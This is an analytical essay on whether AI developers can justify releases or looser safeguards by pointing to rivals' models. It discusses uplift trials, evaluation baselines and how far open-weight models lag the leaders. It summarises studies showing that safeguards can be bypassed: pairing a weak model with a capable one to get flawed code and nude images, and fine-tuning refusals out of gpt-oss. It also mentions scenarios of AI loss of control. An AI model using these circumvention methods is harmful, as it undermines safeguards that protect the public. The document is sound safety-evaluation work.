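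In Jones and colleagues' largest experiment, the attacker wanted working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 300 cases, made from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. They tested every pairing of three capable models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, with five weaker open models from Meta and Mistral. They also tested each model alone, in a single attempt and with the task split into steps, to check that any gain came from having two models and not from splitting the task. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw.

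They ran similar tests on hacking scripts and on realistic nude images of imaginary people. The table gives each model's better result alone and the pair's result together.

| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 11% | 2% | 22% |
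| Nude images, ordinary activities (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Nude images, unrealistic settings (same models) | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Nude images, yoga poses (same models) | 12% | 1% | 54% |

The 43% result was the largest gain among the coding pairs. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral's rose only from 25% to 31%. Combining models nearly always helped, but the benefit ranged from small to very large.

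The study has clear limits. A language model wrote the programming questions and another judged the answers, because expert judgement of about 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues did not try exhaustively to break the capable models' safeguards, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded with one model. All the models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The advantage of combining models is more likely to have persisted, because success tended to rise when either the weaker or the stronger model improved. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to get worse.

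Their result complicates the parity argument. In their set-up, an attacker gains nothing from a second copy of the same model. The advantage comes from differences in what the models are good at or what they refuse to do, and two models with the same overall score can still differ in these ways. A developer that only compares its model with a rival's will miss the effect of an attacker having both. Jones and colleagues also point out that every new model creates new combinations, so developers need to repeat the assessment for as long as a model is in use.

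*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) extends the problem from using two models together to training an open model on a safeguarded model's answers. After that training, the attacker needs only the open model.

In the 1,000-person example, suppose someone with access to both models has a 1.5% chance of success instead of 1%. In the 60% case, the 600 people who now have both models account for 9 expected successes and the 400 newcomers for 4, so the total more than doubles, from 6 to 13. In the 95% case, it rises from 9.5 to 14.75, or 55%, compared with 5% without the combined effect. A high value of s does not prevent this increase, because the misusers who already know the rival's model are the ones who can combine it with the new one.

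### Harm that grows with use

Accidents happen without anyone looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop during heavy use of a chatbot. The number of people harmed is roughly the number of users times the rate of harm per user, and a rival's equally bad record does not reduce either figure for the developer's own product.

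Suppose a careless developer has 100 million users and its model seriously harms one in a million of them each year, or 100 people. A more careful developer also has 100 million users, but its safeguards keep the rate to one in ten million, so its model harms 10. If the careful developer drops its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises from 110 to 200 people a year. Matching the rival's capability and safeguards doesn't keep the total from rising, because the two companies have different customers.

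Widening access is different, and can either lower or raise the total. If the careful developer keeps its safeguards and wins 50 million customers from the careless one, the total falls from 110 to 65. If it instead attracts 50 million people who had not used a chatbot before, the total rises from 110 to 115. For accidents, then, a developer should ask what, if anything, its new users would otherwise have used. A careless rival can be a good reason to expand a safer product, but not to make that product less safe.

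Some proposals would include a model's reach in the measurement of risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from banking regulation and proposes a score for the damage a misaligned model could do. The score multiplies the model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. A developer that widened access would raise its score even if a rival offered an identical model. But the proposal measures reach relative to the most widely deployed model, which brings back the moving baseline, because a developer's score would fall if a rival expanded while the developer's own model stayed the same.

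Systemic risks may also grow with each deployment, though less predictably. Jones and colleagues suggest that one copy of a model on a social media platform might have little impact while many copies could dominate it. An additional model could then do almost no harm until the platform neared a tipping point, a lot of harm at that point, and little further harm afterward.

### Independent failures

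Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, also doesn't require anyone to misuse the model. Williams and colleagues observe that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model like it could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither model fails is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the chance of at least one failure is 1.99%.

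With n developers whose models fail independently, each with probability p:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

amount added by the last developer = p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

If ten developers each have a 1% chance of failure, the total risk is about 9.6%. The tenth adds 0.91 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would add if it were the only developer. When the probability of failure is small, a developer therefore cannot excuse its own risk by pointing to nine others.

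The formula assumes that the failures are independent, but they may not be. Developers use similar methods, so their models may all be safe or unsafe for the same reason. If two models would always fail together, the total probability would stay at 1%. If their failures are only partly correlated, the second model adds less than a full percentage point. However, Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which would make two failures more than twice as bad as one.

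When the probability of failure is high, the arithmetic looks quite different. A reader of the forum post that attacked marginal risk answered its naive estimate of one developer's share with a deliberately extreme case. Three developers are each 80% likely to build a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. With three, it is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The third developer adds only 3.2 points, far less than a third of the total. (If each such system has a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome, the third developer adds 2.88 points to the chance of disaster.)

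Each of the three companies can correctly calculate that the world would be almost as dangerous if it alone stopped. But their contributions add up to 9.6 of the 99.2 points of risk. Counted this way, about 90% of the risk is no company's responsibility, although all of it would disappear if all three stopped.

### Does "someone else will do it anyway" excuse an act?

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when it would have happened even if any one of the people responsible had acted differently. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why this is a problem for consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. If a single act makes no difference, a consequentialist seems unable to condemn it, even when many such acts together do great harm.

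Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish edition of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but argues that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs. Most people do not take the argument seriously in those cases.

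Glover is a consequentialist and finds the argument hard to refute. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, gives his position as "If your action would genuinely make no difference, it isn't wrong." He rejects the popular reply "What if everyone did that?" because it can give disastrous advice. It might be best if every country disarmed, but a country that disarmed alone could be destroyed. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally has the same structure.

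Glover replies that acts seldom make no difference at all. A scientist who refuses weapons work could do something useful with his time instead, whereas the person who takes his place might not have. Refusing on principle can also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover accepts that such side effects will not always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects may have nothing to set against the argument that his refusal makes no difference. Glover contrasts such a person with Bertrand Russell, whose choices had a wide audience.

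Frontier developers are more like Russell, because there are few of them and they watch each other closely. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on this. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may copy its looser ones as well. A company that claims its good example influences the industry cannot consistently claim that its bad example would make no difference.

Glover treats harms that come in degrees differently from all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. AI accidents seem to be this kind of harm, though the victims of each product are often identifiable people. The excuse has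 more force for the availability of a dangerous capability to a determined attacker, which is closer to all or nothing.

Parfit initially gave a different answer, based on what people do together. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, describes the error that Parfit wanted to correct as the belief that, when an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter. In one of Parfit's cases, a man tricks a victim into drinking a poison that will kill within minutes, and a second man then kills the victim painlessly. Neither made the difference between life and death. But they act wrongly because they together harm the victim, who would have lived if both had acted differently. (Courts in some jurisdictions would likewise hold several negligent asbestos companies liable to the same worker, as Williams and colleagues mention.)

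Parfit then changed the case so that the second man kills the victim only because the victim is already dying and because this is the only way to save someone else's life. In this version the second man does nothing wrong, and the poisoner is the real murderer. A developer that points to a rival's model to justify its own release is in the second man's position only if it would have held back if the rival had, and its release does some important good. A company that planned its release before the rival's model appeared, or that was trying to release first, does not meet these conditions.

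Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that consequentialists never need to appeal to what a group does. They can judge each person's act by its expected effects, given what that person had reason to believe. Two gunmen who happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment both act wrongly, because each had reason to think that his shot would kill. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each also acted wrongly in agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot.

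On this later view, what a developer should do depends on how its rivals might respond. Parfit thinks that when a person loses nothing by holding back, and the harm would stop if enough others also held back, the person should hold back if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will. A person who would lose something by holding back alone has to weigh that loss against the chance. Developers are usually in this position because they lose customers and revenue. But even a modest chance of influencing a rival can outweigh the direct effect of a release. In the 95% case above, releasing the model adds 0.5 expected successes. Suppose the rival's model is closed, and there is a 20% chance that the rival would shut out misusers if the developer held back. Holding back then gives 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6 expected successes instead of 10, so releasing the model adds 2.4, almost five times as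 many as before. If the rival's model is open-weight, restraint can only influence future releases.

Some people would refuse to take part in something harmful whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires the character of people who live this way, but objects that others may suffer because of their refusal. In the accident example, for instance, a careful developer that refused to expand would leave 50 million people with the more dangerous product.

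Budolfson defends the excuse against Glover and Parfit, using the example of whether individuals must reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. On this view, people are not required to do something they know would be both burdensome and futile. A developer could use this principle to justify dropping an expensive safeguard that stops nobody. But to know that the safeguard was futile, the developer would have to know three things that equal capability does not establish: that nearly all misusers already have the rival's model, that they would gain nothing from a second one, and that the rival would not have changed course.

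## How do developers show that a release adds little risk?

A developer cannot observe attacks that have not happened. To show that a release would add little harm, it tests models on tasks that resemble parts of an attack, then infers the likely harm from the scores. This usually takes five steps.

1. Choose the threat. A test needs a particular attacker and a particular task, such as a novice trying to produce a known virus, because a model that helps novices may do little for experts.
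2. Choose the baseline and the models that represent it. For an open-weight release, the natural comparison is with the best open-weight models already out.
3. Bring each model to its strongest, which evaluators call elicitation. They remove its refusals, give it tools such as a web browser, and sometimes train it further on the task.
4. Compare the scores with each other and, where possible, with those of human experts.
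5. Infer how much more harm the higher scores would cause.

Developers often stop before the fifth step. Ziosi and colleagues point out that established risk management defines a tolerable risk by its likelihood and severity, whereas AI developers mostly set thresholds for capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk itself. Modellers use historical rates and incident reports to estimate each stage of an attack without language models, then estimate the same stages with language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to attacks such as ransomware against small businesses, assuming that every attacker makes full use of AI. The result is the risk added by AI as a whole, so a developer cannot use it to determine how much risk one more model would add.

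### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually detailed comparison when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that developers of earlier open models had mainly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of an open model's safety because users can remove the refusals. The researchers therefore trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

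In testing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while working through public and internal datasets. One dataset consisted of laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

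In biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 without refusals. The o3 version represented what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless pieces. In cybersecurity, they compared the result only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" level of danger in both fields.

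| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge that is seldom written down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long written answers about making biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting protocols that experts had used but not put online | Clearly better | Worse |
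| Four outside biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing | About the same |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | No comparison | Worse |
| Simulated computer networks | No comparison | Both 0% without hints |

The cybersecurity training barely helped. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to have a 75% chance of solving a professional-level challenge. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

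Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not have the capacity to give the rival models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over the open models, which makes their conclusion safer.

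Other limits could hide risk. The training dataset was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were basic, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Some results had margins of error several points wide. Wallace and colleagues also compared models only by their scores, although they acknowledged that some models are easier to run and retrain than others. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Someone whose hardware cannot run Kimi K2 may be able to run gpt-oss, so the release could give some people new access even if the models' scores are equal.

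OpenAI's researchers warned that developers of open models must consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because risk creep could otherwise raise open models to the high or critical level. Their own case for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on its absolute results. They did not compare it with any other open-weight model in cybersecurity, so their reassurance about that risk came from its poor performance. If gpt-oss and its rivals had all been highly dangerous, the comparison would still have shown a small marginal risk, but OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for release.

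### Trials with people

Scores measure what a model can do by itself, but an attacker also has to understand its advice and carry it out. Randomised uplift trials measure how far people can do both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that mimic making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

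Hong and colleagues compared two groups. One could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

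The trial's result is weak evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They also warned that novices will get better at using AI, and that their result is not a worst-case estimate.

Computer-based trials have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests that both groups took. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.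 The trial was small, and participants knew whether they had been given AI. Its results are probably a better guide to how much AI helps with planning an attack than with carrying one out, because none of the work took place in a laboratory.

Trials are also slow. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out (METR, 2026). The researcher proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This works only if the developer can reverse a release, so the developer of an open-weight model needs the evidence before release.

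### When the control group has AI too

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) recommends that researchers drop the vague label "uplift study" and name the system, the outcome, the population and the alternative the system is compared with. The choice of alternative matters a great deal for parity claims. In both novice trials, the control group had no AI, while the other participants could use models from several developers. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of the leading models of mid-2025, which is relevant to absolute risk, but they could not show how much any one of those models added to the others.

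A trial can show whether a release adds risk if the control group uses an existing model. Anthropic included such a group when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted the critical errors in each protocol, out of 18 possible, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten also had Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. An earlier trial had tested ten people with Opus 4.5.

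The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical errors and did significantly better than the internet group. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 and the Opus 4.5 group 5.6, so the Mythos group made 2.3 fewer errors than the Opus 4.6 group and 1.3 fewer than the Opus 4.5 group. Opus 4.6 appears to be worse than Opus 4.5, although it is newer. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 participants had four days instead of three, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance or to the conditions. A developer that chose its comparison model after seeing such results could nearly halve its measured marginal risk.

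Measuring small differences reliably takes many more participants. For a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement, at the usual 5% level of significance in a one-sided test, each group needs roughly

participants per group = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates. For the rates that Hong and colleagues expected, 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 72, close to the 75 or so that they planned. Suppose instead that 40% of people succeed with a rival's model and 45% with the new one. Each group would then need about 1,670 people. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference between the two models, and a developer might mistake this for proof of parity. Drug researchers who want to show that two treatments are equivalent set the largest acceptable difference in advance, and their margin of error must then fall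 inside it. Developers could do the same.

An attacker who can already use a rival's model will still have it when a new one is released, so a realistic trial would compare people who have the rival's model with people who have both. A trial that gives each group only one model would miss the gains that Jones and colleagues found from combining models. A third group with only the internet would show how much AI as a whole has raised the danger, even if the new model adds little.

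Developers may not run such a trial for every release. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic wrote that it may omit uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible when a model is plainly weaker, but it means that a developer's belief that its model adds little risk can lead it to skip the trial that would test that belief.

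### Baselines that developers do not state

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Chen and Alaga, finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about the baseline they use for marginal risk. It recommends that developers say whether their baseline includes modern AI, disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

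Developers measure added risk against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collected the biological thresholds that its members had in force in May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021. Amazon and Meta compared theirs with publicly available research or tools, without fixing a date. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to a "substantial increase" in someone's ability to cause mass casualties, but did not specify a baseline. Two companies could therefore run the same test on the same model and honestly reach opposite conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum called the choice of baseline an open question.

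A company can also use different baselines for different purposes. OpenAI defined its high level of biological danger relative to the tools available in 2021, but judged how much risk gpt-oss would add by comparing it with other models from 2025. This is reasonable if the company reports the results of both comparisons.

### What a developer can see of a rival's model

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to justify lowering its safeguards because of a competitor has to show that the rival's model has crossed the dangerous threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that matching the rival would not meaningfully increase total risk. A mistake about any of these could lead the developer to loosen its safeguards when it should not.

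Capability is hard to establish even with full access to a model. In May 2025, Anthropic gave its own Claude Opus 4 the stricter ASL-3 protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Small changes to a test can also change which model scores higher. When Anthropic updated a test of practical virology knowledge in 2026, Mythos 5 went from scoring below Opus 5 (0.56 against 0.59) to above it (0.59 against 0.55). Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful. A gap of a few points can therefore establish little, even between two models from one developer.

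A developer can buy access to a closed rival, run tests on it and recruit people to use it, but it can only test the model with its safeguards in place. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to answer. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it refused them, but after the malicious training, the model beat the expert baseline. If gpt-oss had been closed, a rival testing it from outside could easily have missed this ability. OpenAI could remove the refusals from o3 only because o3 was its own model, and its study included no other company's leading closed model.

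Developers can instead rely on what the rival publishes, but Williams and colleagues warn that this may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that are not comparable. Outside testing therefore tends to understate a rival's capabilities, while company announcements can overstate them. A developer that hopes to relax its safeguards has an incentive to believe the announcements.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 paper, argues that companies should publish test results from both before and after they apply safeguards, which they rarely do. With both sets of results, outsiders could tell how much of a model's apparent safety came from its safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting what chemical and biological tests measured, how developers ran them and how the results affected decisions.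 If developers adopted it, their reports would be easier to compare, though each company would still be evaluating its own models.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A developer can test what a rival's model refuses, whether attempts to trick it succeed and how much its safeguards obstruct users. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, for example, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. But they used the models through a research tool, which may not behave like the companies' own products. Outsiders also can't see whether a company reviews suspicious conversations later, closes accounts, removed dangerous material before training or protects the weights well against theft. Companies may keep these measures secret for good reasons, and different techniques can achieve the same protection.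 All this makes a rival's safeguards look weaker than they are and the parity argument look stronger.

Even with perfect information about its rival, a developer would have to predict how loosening its own safeguards would change total risk. Neither OpenAI's "meaningful" increase in risk nor the "small" one in Anthropic's old clause was quantified. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure may bias the judgement, since a company can easily overrate its own safety measures and underrate those of others.

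Open-weight rivals are much easier to assess than closed ones. A developer can download the model, remove its refusals and train it as an attacker would. It doesn't have to account for hidden monitoring, because whoever runs the model controls everything around it. This testing takes effort, as OpenAI's failure to do it for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen shows, but it requires nobody's permission. A developer's parity claim therefore deserves more trust when the rival's weights are public.

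### Testing each other's models

Developers could learn more about closed rivals by cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, and Williams and colleagues mention this as the kind of exercise that could support comparisons. For a parity claim, it would be most useful for two companies to exchange access to model versions without refusals, along with descriptions of the safeguards that outsiders cannot see.

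Another option is for one organisation to run the same tests on different developers' models. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). They tested seven open models and six closed ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for skills such as hacking, manipulating people and copying themselves to other machines. Using the same tests makes the results comparable, but an outside laboratory can test only the closed models that companies choose to offer, and the results age quickly. This round covered only models available by the end of January 2026.

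An independent evaluator can examine more than what companies publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed unpublished evidence from the companies. Each company received a private report and had a say over which of its confidential evidence became public. The project concerned AI agents that might deliberately cause harm inside the companies, not misuse by the public, so it did not test parity claims. The same arrangement could be used to test them, because an evaluator could compare two companies' models and safeguards without revealing either company's secrets to the other. Both companies would have to consent, and a careless developer, the kind whose model others cite to justify loosening their own safeguards, has the least reason to agree.

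## How far behind the leading models are rivals and open-weight models?

The best measurements of how far rivals trail the leading models cover open-weight models, because anyone can test these without asking the developer. Evaluators usually express the gap as the number of months between an open-weight model and the earlier closed model whose scores it matches. Estimates from 2026 range from three to eight months, partly because evaluators tested different skills and counted from different dates.

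### The measurements

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed figures on hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest require ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

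On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. On the ranges, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's headline estimate is therefore a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits the best open model better than open models in general. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not a cyber leader even at release.

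The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, measures general ability as well. It uses a method from exam design called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. In May 2026 it put V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months older.

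The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and kept some of them private, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on those. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. A competitor that relied on either developer's announcement would have concluded months too early that the models had reached parity.

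Two later measurements come from outside government. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was the best open-weight model on the index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability by counting the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

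| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
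| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag has clearly shortened since then, but it is less clear whether it is still shortening in cyber skills, because the October figure is no shorter than the July ones. Some of that may be due to different counting methods. AISI counts from one release to the next, so it measures an open model when it is new. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare October's best open model, GLM-5.3, which was already two months old, with the closed models of six to seven months before.

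Closed rivals are much closer to each other. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index at 166 points, just below Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that less than three weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174. A leading developer can therefore often say truthfully that some closed rival has a model about as good as its own, but it can seldom say this of an open-weight model on the day it releases its own.

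### Why a lag in scores is not a lag in danger

A month of lag means more when the leaders are improving faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. If a lagging model follows the same path as the leaders,

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

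If the length of tasks that leading models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a seven-month lag means they can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as their followers can. If it doubles every eight months, a ten-month lag means tasks only 2.4 times as long. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows. AISI adds that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends, and that it does not know whether a faster trend has begun.

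*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 has about as much technical depth as the closed models of its generation on bounded problems. But the model solved none of a set of long attack scenarios on which those models did better, and Irregular says the main gap is in sustained execution. A novice who relies on the model for the whole attack gets nothing if it stalls halfway, whereas a skilled attacker can take over. So the delay before a trailing model becomes as dangerous as the leading ones is probably longer when novices use it than when experts do.

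Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a model that matches the leaders in conversation but is far behind them in cyber capability. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched it on 16 July. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking. Within a week, the two government institutes had tested it together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 was asked to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it achieved full control in none of them, against an average of 20 for the strongest models. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5. The institutes call the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 0 and 20.

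Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model completed it in seven of ten. This gap matters less for attackers who can try many times. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22). Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI put the cost of one long run at about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as 71 V4 Pro runs. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, though, so the calculation applies best to attackers who can practise in private or who have thousands of poorly protected targets.

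Hardware requirements, however, limit who can run the largest open-weight models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. Someone acting alone who wanted to misuse the model would probably need a company to host it, and that company may keep logs and block customers, much as developers of closed models do.

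Better software around a model can shrink the gap without any new model. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness (the program that feeds the model code, runs its tools and tracks its progress) closed most of the difference. Further training after the main run also mattered a lot. GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board, while GLM-5, which has the same base model, did not. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Closed models also gain from better software, but nobody can stop others from improving an open model after its release.

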